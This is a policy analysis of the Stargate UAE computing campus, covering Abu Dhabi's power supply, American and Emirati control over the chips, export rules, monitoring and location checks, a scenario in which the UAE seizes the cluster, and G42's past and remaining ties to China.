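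Water is a smaller problem than one might expect in a desert. Cooling a gigawatt of chips entirely by evaporation would use about 36,000 cubic meters of water a day. That is less than 3 percent of TAQA's wastewater treatment capacity, and the treated water is good enough for cooling towers. Producing the same amount by desalinating seawater would take only about five megawatts. Closed systems with large fans use almost no water but need more electricity in hot weather.

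### Did the Iran war damage the power supply?

Alobaidli told The National that power and water supplies were not interrupted during the war and that none of its assets were damaged. This seems to be true of the grid, but attacks did disrupt the fuel supply. Iranian missiles and drones struck the Habshan gas complex in three incidents in March and April 2026, according to MEED's *Adnoc Gas expects Habshan to hit full capacity in 2027* (2026). Its operator, ADNOC Gas, supplies 60 percent of the country's gas. Habshan was running at 60 percent of capacity in May, according to New Era's *UAE gas complex to resume after attacks*, and at 85 percent by August. A drone attack also set fire to the Shah gas field in March and stopped work there, according to Energy Connects' *UAE Gas Field Set Ablaze as Iran Strikes Hit Energy Supplies* (2026).

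In May, a drone started a fire in an electrical generator at the Barakah nuclear plant. The UAE's nuclear regulator said all four units were operating as normal, while the International Atomic Energy Agency said one reactor was relying on emergency diesel generators, according to PBS's *Drone attack starts fire at UAE nuclear power plant* (2026). A prolonged shutdown of the plant would remove more than a fifth of the country's electricity, far more than Stargate UAE would use.

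The UAE probably kept its electricity supply partly because the war also held back gas exports. EnterpriseAM reported in March that the gas export plant on Das Island was running at very low levels because of constraints on shipping its output, while Qatari gas was still arriving through the pipeline. Gas that the UAE cannot ship abroad can fuel its power plants. A future attack in July that cut the pipeline or disabled Habshan would put more strain on the electricity supply.

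Other governments could also put pressure on the UAE through its energy supply, but most of their options are slow. The UAE gave up uranium enrichment in a 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, so it must buy reactor fuel abroad, and its gas plants need foreign spare parts. But reactors run for well over a year between refuelings, longer than a training run lasts. Qatar could cut off gas through the Dolphin pipeline much faster, though it would lose a customer and provoke a neighbor.

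### Which stage can the grid carry, and when?

The first 200 megawatts add about 1 percent to the peak on EWEC's system, and existing plants can supply that now. For the full gigawatt, Al Dhafra and the solar project should together provide two gigawatts by early 2028, if both keep to schedule. That is more than Stargate UAE will need, but on EWEC's old forecast, the ordinary summer peak also rises by about two gigawatts between 2026 and 2028. With Stargate UAE included, new demand would total 3.2 gigawatts, compared with two gigawatts of new round-the-clock supply. EWEC would therefore have to use most of its reserve on hot nights, add batteries or buy power from Dubai.

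A training site can help close that gap by cutting its power use for a few hours. Developers regularly save copies of a model during a run and can resume from the latest one, so the work isn't lost. Running at half power for six hours on each of the 60 hottest nights would delay a run by about a week. A site that answers users' requests can't cut its power use as easily.

Abu Dhabi does not look able to power the full five-gigawatt campus by 2030. From 2026 to 2030, ordinary growth would add 4.3 gigawatts to peak demand and the campus would add 5.9, for a total of 10.2. Besides the two new sources, EWEC has taken bids for Taweelah C, a 2.5-gigawatt gas plant (Saudi Gulf Projects, *EWEC receives Bids for 2.5GW Taweelah C IPP*, 2025), and proposals for another at Al Nouf of up to 3.3 gigawatts. If all four were finished by 2030, they would supply at most 7.8 gigawatts, which is 2.4 short even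 if no old plant closes. The early 2030s are a more realistic date for the full campus, provided Abu Dhabi soon orders enough plants to cover the shortfall. Before then, two gigawatts of dedicated supply could run about 1.7 gigawatts of computing, but only if other customers did not need the power.

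## How much control do American companies and Washington have over the machines?

American companies could stop most large training runs in the UAE by locking users out of the machines. Microsoft runs its own data centers there, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to run Stargate UAE. But Emirati companies supply the land, power and buildings, and G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. If Abu Dhabi took over that site, it could probably resume training there within months. This is an inference, since nobody has ever seized a large AI cluster.

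### Who fills each role?

Six companies announced Stargate UAE in May 2025. Under their plan, G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco provides network security, according to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, is the sixth partner.

| Role | Stargate UAE | Microsoft's data centers in the UAE |
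|---|---|---|
| Territory | UAE | UAE |
| Owner of the building | Probably G42; not public | Microsoft for existing sites; not public for the new 200 megawatts |
| Owner of the chips | Probably G42, perhaps with Oracle; not public | Microsoft |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Microsoft |
| Developer or main user | OpenAI | Microsoft and its cloud customers, mostly running finished models |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | Nvidia |

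Ownership of the chips at Stargate UAE matters most for control, and it is also the least certain factor. Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user, but adds that "G42 and/or Oracle" may be the buyer. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names the partners but doesn't say which of them owns the chips.

The framework reported in May 2025 would have given G42 a yearly share of the chips, meant for its own cloud and data centers according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. One year's share would be just enough to fill the first 200 megawatts. Filling the whole gigawatt with the same type of chip would take five years' worth, so Oracle or another American company would probably have had to own many of the chips. The July 2026 rule has no cap, so G42 could now buy them all, at least until its permission expires.

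The word "operate" is also ambiguous. The Commerce Department said G42 would operate the campus together with American companies, while the partners named only OpenAI and Oracle as operators of Stargate UAE. These statements may both be right, because operating a data center involves two jobs. One is handling power, cooling, physical security and repairs. The other is controlling the accounts and the software that assigns work to the chips. OpenAI and Oracle could do the second job from the United States while G42's staff did the first. The companies have not published the contract that divides these jobs.

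Microsoft's position is clearer, because it holds the export licenses and the chips that Washington approved in September 2025 go into its own data centers, according to Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region*. But for its next 200 megawatts, Microsoft depends on Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, according to a Reuters report available on LexisNexis. Those chips will be in data centers that a company under Sheikh Tahnoun built and may still own.

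### What can Washington see?

G42 keeps its American chips under what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security controls for buildings, computer systems and staff. G42 says it limits who can enter the halls or log in, screens personnel, logs activity continuously and separates the regulated machines from others. The controls follow principles from NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of security measures that American federal agencies use.

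G42 says it developed the environment under the guidance of both governments. In its statement on the November 2025 chip approval, carried by Gulf Tech News, it also described the environment as approved under the Commerce Department and BIS. The State Department has since called it "already operational", Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026. These statements don't establish how well the system would catch a determined insider, and its logs are of little use to American officials unless G42 shares them.

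G42 announced on February 23, 2026, that it intended to build a "common operating picture," a system showing where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. It also plans to track the work on its clusters cryptographically, down to individual tokens, the pieces of text that models process.

Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before the House Foreign Affairs Committee the next day. He said it "could allow" American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). He also called the plan a pilot and stressed that it was voluntary. The Next Web reported that he thought it might spread to the rest of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains that the UAE joined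 in January 2026.

Some later accounts treat the system as finished. The Next Web writes that G42 built monitoring into its data centers in February, but at that point G42 had announced only that it intended to. After a meeting on March 26, the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the system. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, updated after the July rule, says G42 is "piloting" the system, but it also describes the tracking of every token as if it were already happening. A pilot probably exists, but American officials probably do not yet have a complete live view of G42's clusters.

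The system is designed to reveal users whom American export rules forbid, such as a Chinese company renting chips through an intermediary. Even if completed, it might not reveal a training run that an international agreement forbids. If Core42 rented 100,000 chips to an approved developer for such a run, the system could correctly report that the user was authorized. Officials could still notice the run from its size, because one customer would occupy most of a cluster for weeks.

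G42 would also be reporting on itself. Cryptography can show that nobody has changed a record since a machine created it, but not that every machine is reporting. Someone has to check that by counting the chips in the data centers and comparing the count with shipping records. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who could do some of this work, and Microsoft has its audit rights, but neither would necessarily have access to every site.

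The UAE could switch off a voluntary system at any time, but doing so would itself be a warning. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about two months on the first phase of Stargate UAE, so Washington would have weeks to respond if it noticed the missing data and still had some way to act on it.

### The legal powers

Washington's strongest legal power is over American companies. If an agreement bound the United States, the government could order Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle to stop a run, and they could close the user's account within minutes. Their Emirati subsidiaries would face conflicting orders if Abu Dhabi told them to keep the run going, but the parent companies have far more to lose in the United States than in the UAE. They could revoke passwords from the United States before the legal conflict was settled.

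American power over the chips themselves is more limited. The export regulations count a change of user within a country as a "transfer (in-country)", and the approved list in the Federal Register applies to such transfers too. G42 therefore can't legally sell its chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a license, even if the chips stay in the same building.

A developer who only rents computing time remotely might not count as the chips' end user, because BIS has traditionally not treated such rentals as exports of the chips. The rule also approves government agencies, but it is unclear whether a government research center such as TII, which trained the Falcon models, counts as one. If it does, it could receive chips from G42 without a license.

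The end-use limits in Part 744 of the regulations do not prohibit a civilian developer from training a very large model. If Washington wanted such a limit, BIS could add one, for instance by requiring a license for any training run above the agreement's threshold. BIS could issue that rule as quickly as it issued the one in July, but enforcing it against an Emirati company in the UAE would be much harder.

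Removing G42 from the approved list would stop license-free deliveries, but G42 could still run the chips it already had. BIS could go further and put G42 on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organizations. Suppliers would then generally need a license to send G42 any goods under American export jurisdiction, including many replacement parts and software updates that ordinary companies can buy without one. A listing would also make banks and non-American suppliers afraid to deal with G42. But it would punish G42 after the fact, and a government that had already decided to break with Washington would have expected the listing.

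### Spare parts, software and new chips

Large clusters break down often, which gives their suppliers some influence. Meta reported in 2024 that when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of the stops, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72.

A restart fixes many faults, but if all 220 chip and memory faults had each destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 9 percent a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi would lose roughly 2,200 in a 90-day run, and would still have about two-thirds of its chips after four years without replacements. GB300s could prove less reliable than H100s, and one dead chip can put its whole tray of four out of use until a technician rearranges the parts. If every failure disabled four chips, the 90-day loss would still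 be only about 9 percent.

Cutting off spare parts would therefore wear a cluster down over years but hardly affect a single training run. Operators also keep spares on site and can strip broken machines for parts. Pumps, cables and power supplies come from many countries, so Abu Dhabi could replace them more easily than the chips.

Nvidia's drivers, which let other software use the chips, run from copies on the machines and don't need daily permission from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips have no kill switches or back doors. If that is right, Nvidia can't turn off delivered chips remotely. It could refuse to fix bugs, and engineers in Abu Dhabi couldn't easily fix the ones in the firmware (the chips' built-in software) themselves, because the chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A new flaw might slow a training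 run or force engineers to work around it, but a stable version of the software would keep working.

Refusing to sell the next generation of chips would hurt the UAE more, but only while developers elsewhere kept training more advanced models. Chinese chips could replace only part of what the UAE lost.

### Location checks

Congress may soon require location verification for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, could rely on inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose among these methods and have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, according to the committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

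In the signal-based version, a server at a known place sends a message and the chip replies. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from within 100 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, would need at least about 60 milliseconds to answer a server there. If the chip signs its reply with a secret key, another machine can't easily answer in its place.

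The industry disputes whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical talks that they could do it. The representatives did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

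*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach three chip export bills to the annual defense bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was one of three candidates in November, but Congress has not yet passed the package. If the act became law this month, its requirement could start as late as December 2027. G42 could fill the first phase of Stargate UAE, and perhaps much of the full gigawatt, with chips that arrived before then.

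Rehman objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections, which would let an owner prepare for a visit, and argues that inspectors should come at random or on very short notice. This matters more for small clusters than for Stargate UAE, whose first phase would have about 1,400 racks, too many to remove unnoticed. The more serious limitation for Stargate UAE is that location checks are designed to catch smuggling. If Abu Dhabi seized the cluster, the checks would correctly show that every chip was still in Abu Dhabi. Stopping a seized cluster would require chips that shut down without regular authorization from outside. The text that Rehman quotes requires a way to verify whether chips have been diverted but does not mention shutting them down.

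### What if the UAE seized a cluster?

Suppose the first phase of Stargate UAE is complete, with 100,000 GB300s installed. The United States joins an agreement and tells OpenAI and Oracle to stop training abroad. Abu Dhabi stays out, sends police to the site and orders G42 to train a frontier model there.

OpenAI and Oracle would probably lock every account and erase what they could within hours. The police would secure a building full of working hardware that nobody inside could log in to. People with physical access can usually reset a server and install new software, unless the machine accepts only software signed by its former operator. They would also have to rebuild the network settings for about 1,400 racks, test the links between them and find faulty parts before starting a large training run.

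| What a run needs | Who would have it after a seizure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power, cooling and buildings | Abu Dhabi's utilities and G42 | Established, though G42's ownership of the buildings is likely rather than certain |
| Chips and internal network | Whoever held the site | Inferred; the owner and the number delivered are not public |
| Accounts and cluster software | OpenAI and Oracle, until G42 replaced them | Inferred from their role as operators |
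| Drivers and firmware | G42, from copies on the machines | Inferred; no updates from Nvidia |
| Training code | Emirati labs, using their own and open-source code | Established for runs up to K2-V2; inferred for anything larger |
| Spare parts | G42, from stock and broken machines | Inferred; the size of the stock is not public |
| Engineers | Core42, TII, MBZUAI and anyone they could hire | Inferred |

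Engineers would be the scarcest resource. In late 2025, Microsoft had almost 1,000 employees and related staff from 40 countries in the UAE, including nearly 100 engineers. The engineers' work includes developing products and supporting customers, so only some would know how to run a large cluster. Microsoft also counts nearly 45,000 professionals at its local partner firms, but most of them presumably set up ordinary business software. OpenAI and Oracle have not published comparable figures for Stargate UAE.

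Washington could forbid Americans to help with the training run. Engineers from other countries would have more freedom unless their governments had joined the agreement, but American companies might never hire them if they helped. Abu Dhabi's best hope for staff would be Core42, which already runs AI chips in several countries, and the few dozen people at MBZUAI and TII who have trained large models. G42's technicians would also know the site well if they had maintained the hardware from the start, but if the technicians had worked for OpenAI and Oracle instead, many might leave.

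A prepared team might restart the cluster in a few weeks, and an unprepared one might need several months. The run would also be slower, and at half the chip utilization assumed earlier, repeating Grok 4's training would take more than four months instead of 66 days. Without automatic recovery software comparable to Meta's, the team would make little progress, because at Meta's failure rate a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions to its run, and staff had to make major repairs only three times. Even so, the whole effort could plausibly fit within a year, long before a lack of spare parts became decisive.

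Judging by Microsoft's known licenses, seizing its scattered sites would give the UAE only about a tenth of the first phase's computing power. But G42 would lose Azure, the Microsoft cloud to which it agreed in 2024 to move its most important systems. That could harm the hospitals, banks and ministries that depend on those systems.

If a ministry seized the chips, American law might not treat that as an illegal transfer, because government agencies are on the approved list. The owner could still sue for its property, but that would be a commercial dispute, which Abu Dhabi could settle with money.

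If G42 owns the chips, Abu Dhabi may not need to seize anything. An American ban would force OpenAI to stop using the site, leaving G42 with a data center full of chips and no tenant. G42 could then train a model on its own hardware. If Oracle owns the chips, that would require an open confiscation, which would frighten other foreign investors in the country. It is not publicly known whether the contract gives OpenAI or Oracle the right to remove or disable the hardware when they leave.

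### Does American leverage last?

Supporters of the partnership see the UAE's dependence as an American asset. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, quoted by the UAE Embassy, calls Gulf computing that relies on American companies a "force multiplier for US AI capacity". On this view, the machines in Abu Dhabi are part of an American system, because American companies run them, they use American chips, and G42 has given up Chinese equipment and accepted monitoring to keep its supply of chips. The reported talks about selling a majority of G42 to Americans also fit this view, since G42 would be unlikely to consider such a sale if it felt secure.

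The opposing view is that American leverage comes from chips the UAE does not have yet. In December 2026, with only 200 megawatts nearly ready and G42's permission due to expire in four months, a threat to stop chip deliveries is serious. Once a full gigawatt is running, the same threat only limits expansion. The UAE could also gain some leverage of its own. If OpenAI came to rely on Abu Dhabi for a large part of its computing, the UAE could threaten to cut the power, and OpenAI would press Washington not to provoke the UAE. This resembles Amodei's fear of giving authoritarian governments a hold on the supply chain.

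Dependence seems the better description of the UAE's position now, and it would remain so as long as the frontier kept moving and Abu Dhabi wanted to keep up. But that dependence would matter much less for a single forbidden training run under an agreement that had stopped everyone else. That run would require one full cluster, a few months and a competent team, and once the chips had been delivered, Washington could withhold only some of the people. American ownership of the chips and a binding right to inspect them would make such a run harder, and Washington can demand both most easily before the chips are shipped.

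## How close is the UAE to China?

G42 has cut most of its known ties with China in return for American chips, but the UAE as a whole has kept its Chinese trade, telecom networks and military contacts. G42's earlier record explains much of Washington's remaining distrust. American intelligence agencies reportedly learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and then Chinese missiles. Huawei has courted the UAE since G42 cut those ties, but based on 2025 production figures, it could not have supplied enough chips for even the first phase of Stargate UAE.

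### G42's Chinese partners

Some of G42's ties with China are older than the company. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, previously held senior posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter. Just before G42 was founded in 2018, he concluded a deal between Pegasus and Huawei, according to The Washington Institute. Fortune (2023) reported that Huawei later provided G42's technology infrastructure. G42 also worked with BGI, a Chinese genetics company. BIS added BGI subsidiaries to its Entity List in March 2023 because it feared that their genetic data would help the Chinese government surveil people.

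The New York Times made these relationships a public issue on November 27, 2023. It reported that American spy agencies were examining G42's work with Chinese companies and that the CIA had opened a file on Xiao, who studied in the United States and later gave up his American citizenship for an Emirati one. Xiao responded that he had not finished reading the story. Officials also warned that G42 could have passed the genetic data of millions of Americans to China, according to Asia Times. This was a concern about what G42's partnerships made possible, not a finding that it had happened.

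Five weeks later, in a letter dated January 3, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), Mike Gallagher, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. He wrote that Xiao was affiliated with a large network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses. He also named the university MBZUAI because it worked with Chinese universities that are under American export controls.

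Gallagher's letter is good evidence of who worked with whom. It names companies in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu, and relies on press reports and documents the committee had reviewed. It is much weaker evidence of diversion, because it describes a "significant risk" that American technology would reach G42's Chinese affiliates but gives no case in which it did. G42 denied the allegations. The Commerce Department never blacklisted the company, and two and a half years later BIS put it on the list of approved buyers.

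In July 2024 the UAE's ambassador in Washington "personally intervened" to stop committee staff from meeting G42 and Emirati officials, according to a congressional spokesperson quoted in WebJosh's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. Microsoft had already invested in G42, and the committee wanted to know whether the deal could give China access to sensitive technology.

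### The missile allegation

A more serious allegation appeared in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had gone to Huawei and helped China extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. According to Middle East Eye's summary of the report, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, two people said the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. American officials believed it would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

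According to the report, it was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. Later accounts have been less careful. Senate Democrats wrote that intelligence officials had reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology", but Middle East Eye's summary does not support this. It describes the technology as coming from G42, and if it was not American, that would help explain why there may have been no violation. A policy brief by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, mentions components for targeting and flight systems, while Middle East Eye mentions software.

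The allegation rests on anonymous descriptions of unpublished intelligence. It is still hard to dismiss, because the officials who saw the intelligence took it seriously enough to debate how it should affect cooperation with the UAE. They evidently did not think it ruled cooperation out, because the same administration later approved of Microsoft's investment and made the UAE a Major Defense Partner.

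These allegations concern the years before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers, and none involves advanced AI chips. They are mainly relevant to whether G42's owners would put a Chinese partner's interests ahead of American ones if they expected nobody to notice.

### What G42 gave up, and who checked

In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would replace its Chinese hardware suppliers with American ones because "we cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023). G42 later said that it had sold its stakes in three Chinese companies the month before: ByteDance, which owned TikTok, and two former Huawei businesses, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence* reports an interview in which Xiao said that G42 had sold all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in China.

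The fullest outside account is *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It draws on a visit to the UAE in late 2024 and interviews with officials and executives. A G42 representative said the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware. Another admitted that a sizable part of it had already lost much of its value, so G42 gave up less than that amount.

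The removal of Huawei equipment is the best-supported part of the break. Microsoft officials told the CSIS team that their own staff had visited G42's sites and seen workers removing and discarding it. The White House credited the Microsoft deal with the removal. Both the White House and Microsoft wanted the deal to look safe, but Microsoft also had good reason to make sure the Huawei equipment was gone, because it was about to put its own technology into G42's operations.

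The sale of the Chinese shares is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. CSIS calls this "more of a reorganization than true divestment", which seems right. CSIS also cites a Lunate fund that holds shares in Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies, but that fund tracks a stock index, and ordinary investors around the world own the same shares. Owning shares in ByteDance leaves Sheikh Tahnoun with a financial interest on both sides of the US-China rivalry, though it doesn't give ByteDance access to G42's machines.

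CSIS found it odd that China did not publicly complain when G42 removed Chinese equipment, since Beijing has retaliated against other countries for similar steps. The researchers suspect there may have been a quiet understanding. Beijing may also have decided that one company's hardware was not worth a quarrel with a major trading partner.

The UAE government itself agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, The Straits Times reported in September 2026. The text of the commitment is not public. It could cover G42 alone, or also the state telecom companies, university laboratories and Chinese models that anyone can download. One senior official told the CSIS team that decoupling had to happen in "that isolated part of our economy", which suggests a narrower scope.

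Helberg told the February 2026 House hearing that G42's Chinese ties had been severed "to the best of his knowledge", according to an AGBI report carried by MEXC. He cited thorough due diligence and "verifiable steps" by the UAE government, but did not publish the findings. An intelligence operation also helped ease American suspicions of G42, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in The Jerusalem Post. Bloomberg Government reported that the American and UAE governments agreed in March to more technical exchanges on investment screening. These exchanges could eventually expose holdings like Lunate's.

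G42 has also barred Chinese nationals from working at its data centers, according to Semafor. That makes it harder for Beijing to plant an employee, though an Emirati or European engineer could still pass on secrets.

### The ties that remain

Outside G42, the UAE has continued to work with both powers, often in the same field.

| Field | With China | With the United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | No known large purchases | Nvidia chips for G42, Microsoft and Stargate UAE |
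| AI models | MBZUAI and G42 built the first K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen | OpenAI's models in Abu Dhabi's government |
| Telecom | State company e& works with Huawei on 5G | e& also works with Microsoft and Amazon |
| Trade | Largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023 | Largest American trading partner in the Middle East |
| Military | Joint air exercise in Xinjiang, July 2024 | American forces at Al Dhafra; Major Defense Partner since 2024 |
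| Groups | BRICS, since January 2024 | Pax Silica, since January 2026 |

The UAE's trade with China grew by 34 percent between 2021 and 2023, according to Emirati figures that CSIS cites. Neither government has an obvious reason to give up that trade, and Washington has not asked for this. A government strategist told the CSIS team that complete decoupling from China was "anathema" to Emirati policymakers.

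The telecom ties are more closely related to AI. In February 2024, e& agreed to work with Huawei to make e&'s networks, including its data centers, more energy-efficient. Eight months later, e& signed a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon. CSIS could not tell whether Huawei's work would affect data centers run by American companies. A pledge to cut "AI ties" could leave these telecom ties in place, even though AI services depend on the same networks.

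Military contacts have worried Washington for longer. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the UAE to stop construction at a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi because it suspected the project had a military purpose. Leaked American intelligence from 2023 suggested that work was continuing. According to CSIS, the air exercise in Xinjiang may have given the Chinese air force a chance to learn about Western combat aircraft. The port and the exercise give more reason to worry about the UAE's judgment than about its data centers.

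BRICS, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, is a forum for large developing economies that now includes the UAE and Iran. It imposes no defense duties or technology policy on its members, and shared membership did not stop Iran from attacking the UAE in 2026. Membership gives the UAE regular meetings with China and Russia but is weak evidence of where the UAE would stand on AI.

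Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are another link between the UAE and China. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to TNW's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. An Emirati laboratory can use them without signing a contract or giving Alibaba access to its chips. Washington would find it hard to stop this. Beijing is the more likely obstacle, as it is weighing limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to Reuters reporting in The Jerusalem Post. Even with such limits, the UAE could still use weights it had already downloaded.

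### Which AI group has the UAE joined?

The UAE belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led AI group, and, as far as is publicly known, not to the Chinese-led one. Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven founders, including Japan, Britain and Israel, and aims to reduce its members' dependence on China for minerals, chips and AI. The UAE joined a month later, and Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba described the move as part of a technology partnership built on trust (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, 2026). G42, Core42 and MGX were part of the UAE's official delegation to the group's June summit, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*, 2026).

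Pax Silica is non-binding, and the UAE could sign it without giving up its Chinese trade or its contracts with Huawei. Helberg said around that time that members would have to "implement very specific, pretty strict standards", according to another AGBI report carried by MEXC. But he also said in January that he did not want a "purity test" on dealings with China, according to a September article in Fortune (2026).

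China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. It aims to spread AI skills and technology to developing countries and to support the United Nations' work on AI. It sets no limits on training. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of early August. They include Oman and Iran, as well as Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Indonesia and Ethiopia from BRICS, but not the UAE, India or Egypt.

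TNW put the number at 38 later that month without naming the newest member, which is unlikely to be the UAE. Reuters reported in August that Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups, and its membership alone had caused alarm in Washington. Because the UAE hosts Stargate UAE, a similar move by it would have been much bigger news.

The UAE has avoided criticizing WAICO, and Emirati academics and experts welcomed its founding, according to *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), a Xinhua report published by People's Daily. This is weak evidence of official policy because Xinhua is China's state news agency and had an incentive to quote supporters.

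Washington may be growing less tolerant of the UAE's ties to China. Reuters saw a draft State Department letter warning partners that membership in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives". The letter had not been sent as of mid-August. As written, it would not require the UAE to give anything up, but a future version that covered Huawei's telecom networks would force a much harder choice.

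### Does the UAE still hedge?

In studies of Gulf policy, hedging means keeping useful ties with rival powers so that none of them can leave a country stranded. A hedging state cooperates closely with both sides, unlike a neutral one, but avoids commitments it could not undo. Jean-Loup Samaan's *Strategic Hedging in the Arabian Peninsula* (2018) applies the idea to the Gulf states' growing ties with Asian powers, treating them as insurance against a weaker American commitment. *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States*, from the Saudi research institute Rasanah, explains the Gulf states' work with both Chinese and Western technology companies in much the same way, as a route to strategic autonomy.

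By that definition, the UAE plainly still hedges as a country, and Emirati officials say so openly. Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, said in November 2024 that countries able to navigate between the two powers would get the most out of both. In June 2026, after the UAE had joined Pax Silica, he told Axios (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026) that the country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". The phrase "trusted partners" is a concession to Washington, but the goal is the same as in 2024.

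There is less evidence of a hedge in AI computing. G42 scrapped the Chinese equipment that the UAE might have fallen back on if the US cut off its chip supply. "We put all our eggs in one basket," one strategist told CSIS. G42 does try to avoid depending on Nvidia alone. It is the largest customer of Cerebras, has a partnership with Qualcomm, and wants its software to run on many types of chip. But Cerebras and Qualcomm are also American and subject to the same export controls, so working with them protects G42 from a shortage at Nvidia and hardly at all from US export restrictions.

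The Iran war seems to have pushed the UAE closer to the United States on AI, and its support for the American campaign counted in its favor there in July. UAE policy outside AI has hardly changed, and Mubadala still plans to invest more in China. China is also the main buyer of Iranian oil and has some influence in Tehran, so an Iranian attack on the UAE gives Emirati rulers a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing.

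This arrangement could change if American technology lost its lead. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that they had agreed to decouple from China in AI because they believed the United States was ahead. The UAE chose Huawei for much of its 5G network because Huawei's offer was better, and CSIS thinks the UAE could turn back to Chinese companies in AI for the same reason.

### Could China replace American chips?

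Huawei has tried to win the UAE back. Emirati and Microsoft officials told CSIS that, at the end of 2024, Huawei was using Washington's slow licensing to argue that the United States was an unreliable partner. The company was also a top sponsor of that year's GITEX, a big technology fair in Dubai. One Emirati official conceded that Chinese technology was inferior but said that the UAE had to get advanced technology from somewhere.

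Huawei had few chips to offer. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company had tried to sell its older Ascend 910B chips, in quantities in the low thousands, to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had closed no deals. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress a month earlier that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China.

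Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, performs about 7.8×10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a little under a third of a GB300's speed. Matching the 100,000 GB300s planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE would take:

100,000 × 2.5×10^15 ÷ 7.8×10^14 ≈ 320,000 chips

That is more than Kessler's estimate of Huawei's entire output in 2025. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Abu Dhabi would have needed more than half of them, while Chinese developers were themselves short of chips. Huawei's production may have grown since, but China has been considering export controls on its own chips, according to The Next Web.

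The Chinese chips would also use more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips drew about 560 kilowatts. At that rate, 320,000 chips would need about 470 megawatts before cooling, compared with about 200 for the GB300s. Abu Dhabi could supply the extra power more easily than most places. The engineering time would be a bigger problem, because engineers would have to adapt training software written for Nvidia's chips and find new faults in a system that few people outside China have used at scale.

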